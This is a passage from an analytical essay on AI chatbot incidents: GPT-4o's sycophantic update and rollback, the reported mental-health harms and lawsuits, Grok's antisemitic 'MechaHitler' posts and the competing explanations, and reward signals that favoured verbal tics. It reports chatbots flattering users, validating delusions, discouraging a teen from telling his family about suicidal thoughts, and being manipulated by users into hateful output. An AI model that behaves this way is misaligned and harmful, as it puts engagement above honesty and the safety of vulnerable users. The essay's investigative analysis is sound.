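OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short explanation published after the rollback, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It did not mention a new reward signal, the expert testers or the A/B tests. Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, similarly told Reddit users that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used their feedback. Willison called OpenAI's explanation "relatively thin".

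OpenAI's post of 2 May was much more detailed and more cautious. The company's "early assessment" was that each of the changes "may have played a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy when combined". It said that user feedback could sometimes favour agreeable answers, which had likely amplified the shift. It also said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

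OpenAI's two posts seem to differ on whether training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks was new. The first describes the clicks as a routine part of teaching the company's models, whereas the second describes a reward signal based on them that the April update introduced. Willison (2025), in his note on *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was surprised that OpenAI had apparently never used the clicks this way before, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years. Both posts could be accurate if OpenAI had previously used the clicks for something else, such as choosing training examples.

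In November, Hill and Valentino-DeVries gave a simpler explanation in the Times. They reported that teams met on Monday 28 April, examined what had gone into HH and "discovered the culprit", which was giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Four days later, OpenAI was still calling its view an early assessment and attributing the problem to several changes. The engineers may have been more certain in private than the company was in public. Seven months later, employees may also have remembered the discovery as tidier than it was, or the reporters may have simplified the technical details. The Times had sources that OpenAI's readers lacked, so it may have had good reason to omit the caveats, but it did not describe a test that ruled out the other changes.

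### What later writers left out

Other writers dropped OpenAI's hedges about the cause without having new evidence. Georgetown Law quoted OpenAI as noting that "these changes weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", but left out the preceding words, "we believe in aggregate". The Decoder reported that memory "made the effect even stronger", but omitted both OpenAI's qualifier "in some cases" and its statement that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

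*The User Is Always… a Genius!* attributes the sycophancy to "lapses in quality control", but poor quality control can explain only why OpenAI failed to catch the flattery, not why the model started flattering people.

By July 2026, OpenAI's technical explanation had changed in the retelling. The Innovation Attorney's *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation* said that OpenAI had blamed a reward mechanism based on "aggregated user approval feedback" that weakened the model's "primary accuracy controls". OpenAI had used "in aggregate" to refer to the combined effect of several changes, not to users' clicks, and had never said that its primary signal measured accuracy. A lawyer who relied on the article's version would think that OpenAI had admitted trading accuracy for approval.

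The testers' doubts also sounded stronger as they were retold. FXStreet's *OpenAI ignored experts when it released overly agreeable ChatGPT* (2025) appeared three days after OpenAI's post. By OpenAI's account, the company had considered the testers' impressions and decided to launch anyway, which may be no better than ignoring them but is different. After the Times investigation, The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reported that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had "warned against the release". The Times had reported that the team found HH "off" and discussed its sycophancy, but not that anyone recommended stopping the launch.

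These changes closely resemble those Latour and Woolgar described, but not every writer made them. On the day OpenAI published its longer post, Willison quoted the hedged passages at length and noted that memory was "not definitively the cause". He compared the post to a good report on a service outage. It probably helped that he was writing about the post itself, while most later writers had other subjects and just needed a sentence on what had happened in April.

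### The version that came back

The rollback restored GG, a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had released in late March, as the default for hundreds of millions of people. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was also sycophantic. OpenAI knew this but did not want to revert to an even earlier version, because GG had brought gains in maths, science and coding.

Altman's remark about "the last couple of" updates was an early public sign of this, and few people seem to have noticed it. If two updates were at fault, undoing one could not fully fix the problem. OpenAI described the restored version as having "more balanced behavior". It may well have been more balanced than HH, but the company published no measurements for HH, GG or the version before them, so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem the rollback removed. Willison carefully reproduced OpenAI's hedges about the cause, but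 those hedges concerned only HH, and the posts he quoted no longer addressed whether the fault was older.

There were also earlier signs in March, when Altman and other leaders received an influx of emails from people who had extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT. They felt that it understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman forwarded the messages to several lieutenants and asked them to investigate. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this "got it on our radar" as behaviour the company had not seen before.

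The emails were a weak signal. The head of a famous company presumably gets strange letters all the time, and delighted customers are not an obvious sign of a fault. OpenAI could have looked for more evidence in its own records, but its investigators were then searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation, not distress. It is unclear whether the emails arrived before GG's release in late March. If they did, the behaviour began with an even earlier version.

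The accepted account, that OpenAI fixed a bad update in four days, leaves out most of the mental health crises reported among ChatGPT users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had crises during conversations with the chatbot. Nine were hospitalized and three died. They describe people returning to ChatGPT for hours a day throughout the spring and summer. The update, HH, was available for less than a week. It could have contributed to some of these cases, but it can't explain those that began before its release or continued long after the rollback.

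The April update can't explain the chatbot's responses in the best-known case. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, began talking with ChatGPT about suicide in March. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family. Lawdragon's *The Attorney Who's Been Ahead of Big Tech for Decades* (2026) points out that he died on 11 April, less than three weeks before OpenAI's rollback statement. HH came out about two weeks after his death, so the responses he received must have come from GG or an earlier version.

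Hill and Valentino-DeVries went further than this evidence in the opening lines of their Times article, writing that OpenAI had turned a dial and "inadvertently" destabilised some people's minds. The individual cases are well reported, but a collection of crises can't show how many would have happened anyway. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had earlier surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used ChatGPT more.

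OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It analysed those conversations after replacing GPT-4o as the default, so the figure doesn't measure the effects of the GPT-4o versions HH and GG. Mental health professionals told the Times that OpenAI might be understating the risk because between 5% and 15% of people may be prone to delusional thinking, though that range doesn't measure how many people the chatbot harmed.

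### Retirement and lawsuits

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, a less flattering model, in August 2025. After many people objected, it soon gave paying customers access to GPT-4o again. It retired GPT-4o for good on 13 February 2026, officially because daily use had declined to only 0.1% of users. But according to the Wall Street Journal, as summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, officials had said in internal meetings that the model's potential for harm was difficult to contain.

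OpenAI may have withdrawn GPT-4o both to clear out old products and because of its sycophancy. It withdrew four other models on the same day, including GPT-5, which suggests the first reason played a part. But *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reports that GPT-4o was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy, so the problem had outlasted the rollback by more than nine months. The Innovation Attorney wrote that OpenAI retired the model "specifically citing the sycophancy problem", which presents a reported private concern as a public admission.

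The model also had defenders. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that the model had talked him out of a suicide attempt. As with the accounts of harm, nobody can know what would have happened without the chatbot.

Most of the lawsuits make allegations that go beyond what OpenAI described in its posts about April. Raine's parents sued in August 2025, and their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that ChatGPT drew him away from people who could have supported him. In November, Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law Project (2025) announced seven more suits and alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic". GPT-4o was released in May 2024, almost a year before testers raised doubts about HH in April 2025, so those doubts can't be evidence of the alleged warnings. If the plaintiffs have evidence of warnings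 from 2024, it would be new and important.

Some plaintiffs allege that the flattery was deliberate. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), which concerns a user's suicide, alleges that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to keep people engaged through sycophantic conversations. OpenAI wrote that HH had reinforced negative emotions "in ways that were not intended". The public evidence fits something in between. OpenAI tried to build a chatbot that people liked and came back to, and HH did well on both counts, but that doesn't show that anyone wanted it to endorse delusions. A court may still decide that the company should have foreseen the consequences of pursuing those goals.

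Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026 (Florida Attorney General, *Complaint*, 2026). According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, which itself calls sycophancy a "designed feature", the complaint treats OpenAI's statement about a single update as evidence about GPT-4o as a whole. The statement doesn't prove Florida's broader claim, but the claim may still be right, and it is closer to Altman's first post and the Times investigation than OpenAI's official account is.

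Eight more state attorneys general sued on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that these suits present sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulated users to increase engagement and build dependency. All of these remain allegations.

Courts have so far decided little beyond procedure. In February 2026, a California court coordinated the private cases. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts 12 cases and The Decoder counts 13, possibly because the judge declined to include one case for the time being, as the order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) records. The court found that the cases shared questions of law and fact, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*. That finding supports hearing them together but does not decide who is right.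 Around the start of December 2026, the families were still waiting to learn whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026).

No internal record of the decision to launch HH appears to be public, though the lawsuits may eventually produce better evidence. A court unsealed some internal OpenAI documents in September 2026, but they came from a dispute with news publishers and concerned AI's threat to journalism (Katz, *OpenAI’s Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an ‘Existential Threat’*, 2026). In June, New York's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of 42 states and asked for details about sycophancy (Harvey, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*, 2026). OpenAI told Bloomberg Law that it was cooperating (*OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026).

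### Were the testers' doubts a clear warning?

OpenAI wrote that, "looking back", the testers' impressions "were hinting at something important". Fischhoff's experiments suggest that anyone who knows how the launch went will find it hard to judge how strong the hint was beforehand. "Slightly off" could describe a model that is dangerously sycophantic or one with a minor flaw, such as using too many exclamation marks.

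The value of such a doubt depends on how often testers also express doubts about harmless updates. In an invented example, 10 of 100 updates have a serious personality fault, and testers feel uneasy about 8 of those 10. If they also feel uneasy about 27 of the 90 harmless updates, an update that raises doubts has a 23% chance (8 in 35) of having a serious fault. That chance rises to about 64% if they are uneasy about only 4 or 5 harmless updates. It falls to 13% if they are uneasy about 54, and a manager could then reasonably regard their complaints as routine.

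OpenAI has not published the real figures. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, but did not say what testers thought of the others. Their opinion of GG would be especially useful, because if they had also called it "off" and the launch had seemed to go well, managers would have had a reason to discount the same remark about HH, much as NASA's engineers grew used to damaged O-rings. But GG was sycophantic too, so the testers would have been right about it even though their warning looked like a false alarm.

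The warning looks clearer in the Times investigation than in OpenAI's post. A member of the Model Behavior team, which handled ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had thought HH seemed off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. Both could be literally true if the team used the word on Slack but not in its formal test reports. OpenAI did acknowledge having discussed the risk "for a while". The employees may also have remembered a vague unease as a precise diagnosis, since they spoke months after the word "sycophancy" had become common in headlines. The Slack messages would be dated and could settle much of this. Georgetown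 Law had called for internal messages and testers' reports of this kind in July 2025, before the Times revealed that the channel existed.

If the employees are right, OpenAI's managers knew of a specific, testable problem. Even if the testers said only that HH felt off, that weak warning deserved a follow-up. OpenAI described its choice as either launching the update or withholding it because of subjective impressions. It could also have delayed the launch for a few days, asked the testers for examples, and tested both HH and GG on 100 bad business plans. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, and OpenAI was already working on its own. A short test would have been worth running even if the chance of a serious fault had been only 13%, so this criticism doesn't rely on hindsight.

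Comparing the update with the previous version might still have given false reassurance, because the previous version was also sycophantic and the update would have looked only somewhat worse than normal. The comparison would also have needed an older version of GPT-4o or a fixed standard for how honest an answer should be.

OpenAI has since promised to consider blocking launches over personality problems, and to act on testers' impressions even when A/B tests look good. With the first set of invented figures, that rule would delay 35 out of 100 updates, 27 of them harmless. After enough needless delays, managers would be tempted to overrule the testers again, unless the testers could describe what felt "slightly off" in a way others could check.

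## What made Grok praise Hitler?

When Grok praised Hitler on X in July 2025, its maker, xAI, blamed a few lines of old instructions that a software update had added to the chatbot's prompt, whereas OpenAI had traced GPT-4o's flattery to training. Other people blamed Grok's users, a different instruction that xAI had published days earlier, or Grok's training. Outsiders had more evidence than they'd had for Tay or Sydney, because xAI had been publishing Grok's system prompts since an earlier scandal in May.

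### The May episode and the published prompts

On 14 May 2025, Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball, animals and taxes. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes a user who asked Grok to check a report of a pitcher's pay and got a paragraph about attacks on white farmers. xAI said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, but did not name the person.

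This explanation was easy to believe because retraining was unlikely to put one subject into answers about everything overnight, whereas an added instruction could do it at once. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, had suggested the system prompt as a possible cause before xAI gave its explanation, though he told 404 Media that there were other possibilities. There was also a precedent from February, when users who asked Grok to show its reasoning found an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI engineer confirmed that an employee had added it.

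After the May episode, xAI posted Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where developers share code and record each change. The first prompts posted included the line "You are extremely skeptical", according to *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*. Anyone could now read these standing instructions, see when xAI changed them and rerun the model with an older version of the instructions.

Outsiders could not check the May explanation by running the altered prompt to see whether it produced the strange replies. xAI never published that prompt, as Kröger and Barkett (2025) point out in *Don't Change My View*. Publishing a prompt also doesn't prove that the live chatbot uses it.

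In the same month, Grok wrote that it was "skeptical" of the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had not clarified whether this reply was related to the unauthorized change. News headlines attributed the "programming error" explanation to Grok itself, which is a poor source on its own faults. But when members of Congress wrote to xAI in July, they treated the company's statement as covering the Holocaust reply too (Senator Hickenlooper's office, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025). The line about being extremely skeptical could also have caused the reply, without any unauthorized change.

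### From the weekend update to the apology

Musk complained in June that Grok was "parroting legacy media" and asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to train it on. On 4 July, he announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly".

xAI then changed the published prompt. It told Grok to assume that subjective views from the media were biased, and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* has this in place by Sunday 6 July, while Lucas Hansen, a cofounder of the nonprofit CivAI, told Fortune (2025) that it happened on Monday.

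xAI later said that an update to code "upstream" of Grok went live at about 11 p.m. California time on Monday 7 July, according to a summary by the news site Maginative. By the next morning in Poland, users who asked Grok about politicians were getting obscene insults. Similar questions had brought neutral answers a day earlier, according to *MechaHitler*, a video reconstruction by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

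Around 8 a.m. in California, a troll account on X using the name Cindy Steinberg and a stolen photograph caused outrage by celebrating the deaths of children in floods at a Christian summer camp in Texas. Grok remarked on the surname and added "every damn time", a phrase from an antisemitic meme. When a user asked which 20th-century figure would best deal with the problem, Grok named Hitler, and in another reply it described camps approvingly. It also called itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character.

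xAI switched off Grok's text replies at 3:13 p.m., a little over 16 hours after the update, and set about deleting posts. In a statement that CBS News quoted, the company said it had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". Late that day, it removed the "politically incorrect" line from the published prompt. Musk blamed manipulation by users on 9 July and launched a new model, Grok 4, the same evening. The full apology is dated 12 July, although Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* places it late on Friday night, 11 July. It blamed "deprecated code", which normally means old code that developers intend to stop using.

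### Manipulation by users

Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". Many people did try to manipulate it. The question about a 20th-century figure invited a shocking answer, and 80,000 Hours traces the name MechaHitler to a user's reference to the game. When Grok refused to write about sexually assaulting Will Stancil, a left-wing commentator, users got around this by making the request hypothetical.

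Screenshots may not show everything users did to elicit Grok's replies. In *No, Grok, No*, the blogger Mowshowitz warned that a message to Grok could carry instructions that readers can't see. He also thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that Grok had proclaimed itself MechaHitler, though "only a bit".

But people had been provoking Grok since late 2023, so provocation doesn't explain why their attempts began to work so much better that Tuesday. It also doesn't explain the reply about Steinberg well. According to Maginative, a user had asked Grok to identify a person in a screenshot, and Grok supplied both the name and the remark about it. The Forward's *Calling itself 'MechaHitler,' Elon Musk's AI tool spreads antisemitic conspiracies* likewise describes Grok attaching the name to a photograph of a woman. CBS News reported that Grok acknowledged the apparent misidentification several times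 but went on making antisemitic comments, sometimes in the same conversation.

For this reason, the historian Angus Johnston objected that Grok had started some of the antisemitic content itself. Whoever chose the account's invented Jewish surname probably hoped it would draw antisemitic replies. But asking Grok who is in a picture does not manipulate it into remarking on Jewish names, and users who corrected it were trying to steer it away from such remarks.

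In a post quoted by PC Gamer, Musk also blamed "a system prompt regression" that had let people manipulate Grok. A regression is a fault that appears when a change to software breaks something that used to work, so this version of his explanation already placed part of the cause inside the company.

### The "politically incorrect" line

Outsiders quickly settled on the published instruction as the explanation because they could read it. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told Czopek that "a single sentence can fundamentally change the way these systems respond to people". Aaron Reichlin-Melnick, who works for a pro-immigrant nonprofit, noticed that xAI had deleted the line and suggested that the line might have caused the outburst, according to *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing "woke filters"*. A company under that much pressure would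 probably remove a suspicious line before it knew whether the line mattered, so the deletion may not have been the admission it appeared to be.

Telling a chatbot to be politically incorrect could well make it more partisan, and the New York Times tested something close to this. According to The Decoder, Times reporters used Grok's programming interface to ask it 41 political questions with prompts that xAI had published on different dates. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to choose with the 16 May prompt but named the left with the 6 July prompt. The Times, as quoted by FlowingData (2025), reported that by 11 July more than half the answers had moved to the right and about a third, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left. A business version without these instructions gave more neutral answers.

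The test shows that xAI could shift Grok's politics by editing a few lines, though not always in the direction Musk wanted. It doesn't show that the same lines could produce praise of Hitler, because the questions came from an opinion survey rather than from threads full of trolls.

Some of the change in Grok's answers may also have come too early for the published line to explain it. Mowshowitz reproduces an exchange in which Grok wrote that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental", and a user pointed out that the published prompts hadn't changed. Either something else had changed Grok's answers, or the file on GitHub lagged behind the live prompt.

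Mowshowitz did not believe that the line permitting Grok to be politically incorrect could have caused the Hitler posts by itself. He was "very confident" that adding it to the prompts of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would have caused nothing similar, but he reported no test of this. He took more seriously another user's point that a larger prompt change two days earlier had removed warnings about relying on X posts and web results. Treating any post on X as reliable would explain much more than permission to be politically incorrect.

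The Decoder reported that Grok 4's prompt contained a similar permission around the model's launch. On 15 July, xAI also restored the line for the public chatbot, apparently without a repeat of the 8 July incident. This is evidence that the line alone was not enough to cause the behavior, although by then xAI had also introduced its hate-speech filter and removed the code it blamed.

### Old instructions and nearby posts

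xAI said the upstream update had appended a set of old instructions to Grok's prompt, including one that called it a "maximally based" AI. ("Based" is slang for openly indifferent to what others think.) In a technical statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the company said it had run "multiple ablations and experiments" to find the lines responsible. An *ablation* removes one part of a system to see what changes.

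xAI blamed three of the lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the "tone, context and language" of a post and reflect them in its response. The last told it to reply "just like a human", to keep the reply engaging and not to repeat what the post already contained.

Together, these lines could lead Grok to write harmful replies. When a user tags Grok, its input includes the earlier posts in the thread, and perhaps other posts it finds by searching X. If the thread is a string of Nazi jokes, another Nazi joke would match the tone, entertain the reader and add something new. Grok's reply then becomes part of the input for its next reply in the thread, as happened in Sydney's long conversations.

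80,000 Hours suggests that the loop may have extended beyond single threads. Users shared screenshots of Grok's worst replies, so Grok could have come across its own Hitler persona when it searched X for what people were discussing. Something similar happened a week later. According to Willison (2025), xAI explained on 15 July that Grok 4, when asked for its surname, had searched the internet and found the MechaHitler meme. xAI added a line to the prompt requiring responses to come from Grok's "independent analysis".

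The old instructions explain several things that are hard to account for with the other explanations. One of the Polish replies began with "Exactly" and repeated a user's obscenity. In another thread, users were spelling out a racist slur one letter at a time, and Grok joined in. It also praised Hitler in some replies and called him a genocidal monster in others, as one would expect if it was copying the tone of whoever was talking to it. Mowshowitz noted that by all reports the private version of Grok, used outside public threads, behaved normally throughout.

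The start of the incident also fits this explanation, because the obscene Polish replies appeared within hours of the update. But these and the other bad replies stopped because xAI switched off Grok's text replies, so the end of the 16 hours isn't evidence that removing the code fixed the problem. xAI's experiments would be better evidence, though the passages Willison quotes don't include counts, so it's unclear whether the three lines raised the rate of such replies from 1% to 2% or from nearly zero to 50%.

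Johnston's objection applies to this explanation as well as to Musk's, since Grok can't copy the tone of a bigoted thread before anyone has been bigoted in it. xAI's technical statement refers to "prior posts in the thread", which is hard to reconcile with the Steinberg reply. But its apology refers more loosely to "existing X user posts", which could include antisemitic comments about Steinberg that Grok had found elsewhere on the site. A log of what Grok fetched before it wrote that reply would settle the matter, and if it exists, xAI probably has it.

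Mowshowitz also quotes an exchange in which Grok agreed that a particular group puts subversive themes into films, and named Jewish executives. He places it before the worst of the posts, and it seems to date from the holiday weekend. If so, it came before the 7 July update, so the old instructions can't have caused it. The user's questions were leading, and the "politically incorrect" line may or may not have been in force yet. The exchange was much milder than the later posts, but it suggests that Grok was already moving towards them.

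### The model's training

None of the three lines that xAI blamed mentions Jews, so Grok must have learned the surname meme in training or from posts it had just read. Chatbots had made such remarks before (The Intercept, 2025). But, as with Sydney, unless Grok was trained differently from other chatbots, training can't explain why they behaved better.

On 9 July, before xAI's apology, Mowshowitz thought it natural to presume that fine-tuning was the cause, partly because Musk's posts had implied that xAI was adjusting the model. He also raised the possibility of *emergent misalignment*, the finding that training a model to behave badly in one narrow area, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in general, including by expressing Nazi sympathies. One person he quoted thought it more likely that xAI had tried to extract a political ideology from the X users Musk follows.

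Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, thought the weekend update was probably a "soft launch" of Grok 4 and that fixing the model would probably mean retraining it, according to Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*. 80,000 Hours also refers to "decent evidence" that a new model was behind the posts, but doesn't describe it. Futurism reports that a person who had worked closely with Grok models told The Information that the underlying model probably had no Nazi tendencies, but that the new version on X seemed to lack basic controls that developers normally add after pretraining.

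A new or badly adjusted model would explain why Grok's behavior drifted over the weekend and persisted after users corrected it. If the model ran only on the public account, that would also explain why the private Grok stayed normal. It explains less well why Grok's replies in Polish changed suddenly between Monday and Tuesday, or why Grok condemned Hitler in one reply and worshipped him in the next.

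The explanations are compatible. In *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*, the journalist Read thought that a badly worded prompt and new training data had probably both contributed, and that Grok might also have been imitating Musk. Grok 4 was later found to search for Musk's opinions before answering some political questions. xAI explained that the model identified itself as xAI's and searched for the company's views to align its answers with them. This is decent evidence about Grok 4, but it applies to the public chatbot of 8 July only if the two were the same model.

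### "Independent of the underlying language model"

In its apology, xAI called the cause "independent of the underlying language model that powers @grok". This could mean that the company had not changed the model that week, only the text it was given, or that the model's own character did not matter and any chatbot with the same instructions would have done the same. The first meaning is quite plausible. The second is much harder to believe, but a reader could easily take the sentence that way.

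Around the time of the apology, Musk wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". He was describing how hard it was to find a prompt that avoided both "woke" answers and MechaHitler, so he may not have been explaining the outburst. But if the model made MechaHitler hard to avoid, the model's own tendencies evidently mattered.

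Researchers could distinguish between the possible causes by rerunning the 8 July threads, as Grok received them, on both Grok and another company's chatbot, each with and without the old instructions. The numbers below are invented.

| Antisemitic replies per 1,000 reruns | Without the old instructions | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 2 | 100 |
| Another chatbot, if the model hardly matters | 2 | 95 |
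| Another chatbot, if the model matters a great deal | 2 | 5 |

In both cases, an ablation by xAI would find that the instructions raise Grok's rate from 2 to 100. Only the other chatbot's result shows whether Grok was unusually susceptible to them. To check the narrower meaning, xAI could run the same threads, with identical prompts, on the model from before 4 July and the model from 8 July.

No outside group appears to have published a full test of this kind. Running one now would be difficult because xAI deleted many of the posts and the search results from that day are gone. The Times experiment varied the instructions but did not try them on other companies' models.

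In their experiment, Kröger and Barkett try to detect a change in a chatbot by asking it the same questions many times on two occasions, a method they adapted from Levin and colleagues. They convert each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, average the lists in each batch, and measure how similar the two averages are. To find out whether the difference could be chance, a program repeatedly shuffles the answers to each question between the batches and recalculates the similarity. If the real batches are less alike than at least 95% of the shuffled ones, something has probably changed.

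They tried this on Grok 4, comparing its published prompt with a version they rewrote to favour a conservative Christian worldview. The method classified all 50 comparisons correctly, 37 with a changed prompt and 13 without. With shorter prompts on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4, it was right 95% to 100% of the time.

If someone had sampled the public Grok's answers every few hours in July, the test might have raised an alarm overnight, while the prompt on GitHub still looked the same. It would not have identified the cause, because a retrained model, a new search setting or even a typing error in a prompt could trigger the same alarm.

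In January 2026 the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, ranked six models on how well they detected antisemitism and other extremism. Grok came last, according to Swindle (2026), in *ADL Ranks Grok as the Worst AI Chatbot at Detecting Antisemitism*. Tom's Guide reported that Grok was particularly weak at keeping track of context over several turns and at analysing images and documents with harmful content. Six months after xAI removed the old code, Grok still handled this material worse than other chatbots did. This is some evidence against the broad reading of xAI's claim, but it is indirect, because xAI had released new models in the meantime and recognising antisemitism is a different task from refraining from it.

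### Two instructions, one story

The published line about politically incorrect claims and the old line about people who are politically correct are similar enough to be mistaken for the same instruction. But the published line had been public since the weekend, and the old one, if xAI is right, had come back by accident.

Later accounts favour either the published prompt line or xAI's explanation, which blamed deprecated code. The Decoder's summary of the Times investigation cites the published line, reporting that Grok praised Hitler "after being told to be 'politically incorrect'" and that xAI then apologised and temporarily rolled back the prompt. Someone who read only this summary could believe that xAI had admitted the published line was at fault, which it never did. Maginative accepted xAI's explanation but attributed the posts to "new instructions" rather than deprecated code.

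80,000 Hours also accepted xAI's account and added to it. xAI said a change "triggered an unintended action" that appended the instructions. In the 80,000 Hours video, "an unnamed engineer performs an unintended action on the live code", and the fault later becomes an example of "misclicks". xAI's sentence doesn't mention an engineer making a slip, and the software could just as well have performed the action automatically. The video also calls the instructions a shelved prompt that was "never supposed to see the light of day", whereas deprecated code is usually code that was once in use. These small changes turn a vague technical sentence into a story about one person's mistake, much as Cook and Woods would have expected.

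Governments reacted mainly to what Grok had posted. Poland said it would report xAI to the European Commission over remarks about Polish politicians, and Turkey blocked some of Grok's content after it insulted the country's president. Members of Congress did ask about causes in their letter, including whether xAI had seen signs of antisemitism in its evaluations before the updates of 14 May and 4 July and, if so, why it had released them. But xAI said that the May change had bypassed review and that the July fault came from separate code added three days after the 4 July update. The company could therefore have answered the question truthfully without revealing how it had tested the code it blamed.

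## Which minor complaints proved right, and which alarming stories proved wrong?

The Tay, Sydney, GPT-4o and Grok incidents became famous because something went visibly wrong. Such cases can show how a company missed a fault, but not how well it usually triages reports. Suppose two companies each receive 1,000 reports of odd behavior a year, 50 of which point to real faults. One company finds 45 and the other finds 5. If each has one missed fault that makes the news, they look equally careless. To tell them apart, a reader would also need to know about the faults they caught early, the complaints they rightly set aside and the false alarms that wasted their time.

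| | The report pointed to a real fault | The report was wrong or went beyond the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People believed it or acted on it | Complaints about Claude, from late August 2025; ChatGPT's goblins, in 2026 | Facebook "shutting down" its bots, 2017; GPT-4 losing its abilities, 2023 |
| People set it aside | Gupta's complaint about Sydney, 2022; the first count of goblins, November 2025 | ChatGPT's frogs, 2026 |

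Complaints that were rightly dismissed are the hardest cases to find, because companies rarely write about complaints that proved unfounded. In one very small example, OpenAI was looking for creatures that its models mentioned too often, checked "frog", and found that most uses were legitimate.

Many complaints can't go in the table because nobody has settled them. On 2 September 2026, the day after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, The AI Downside's *‘Absolutely Horrendous’* (2026) collected posts from paying users who thought the new model was worse, and from others who defended it. On 27 October, OpenAI said only that it was investigating "a potential issue" in a status notice titled *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026). Users make complaints like these after almost every release, so the complaints alone are poor evidence of a fault. *Verbal tics in frontier language models*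 (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of repetitive AI prose, adds that users' reports can't show how common a problem is, because nobody knows how many conversations they come from.

### A researcher's hunch about goblins

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking ChatGPT's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times and asked colleagues to include them in the check. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%.

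OpenAI decided that the 175% rise in the word "goblin" did not look especially alarming. The word appeared 2.75 times as often, which can still be very rare. If one answer in 100,000 mentioned a goblin before the rise, fewer than three did afterwards. OpenAI has not published the actual rates, as the blogger Bogdanovici pointed out. A goblin in a metaphor also does little harm, so leaving it alone was defensible.

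Mentions of goblins became much more common with GPT-5.4, a few months later. By then, users could choose among several ChatGPT personalities, each with its own system prompt. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* cites OpenAI charts comparing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2. Mentions rose by 3,881% with the "Nerdy" personality, 737% with "Quirky", 265% with "Friendly" and 64% with the default, but fell with "Efficient" and "Professional".

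The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI reasoned that the mentions would have been spread more evenly if the models had simply picked up an internet trend.

The concentration still had more than one possible explanation. Nerdy's system prompt asked for a playful mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language", and this could have produced some mentions of goblins without any special training. People who chose Nerdy might also have asked more questions about fantasy games.

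### What the reward signal preferred

OpenAI next looked at the model's training. It used Codex, its coding tool, to compare the reward scores of answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with those of answers to the same task that contained neither word. Comparing answers to the same task matters because answers to a question about a fantasy game would mention goblins regardless of the reward.

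Suppose the task is to explain why a program is slow. In one answer, the cause is a loop that runs too many times. In another, it is "a little goblin" in the loop. If the second answer keeps scoring higher, training will make the model more likely to mention goblins, even though nobody has written a rule about them.

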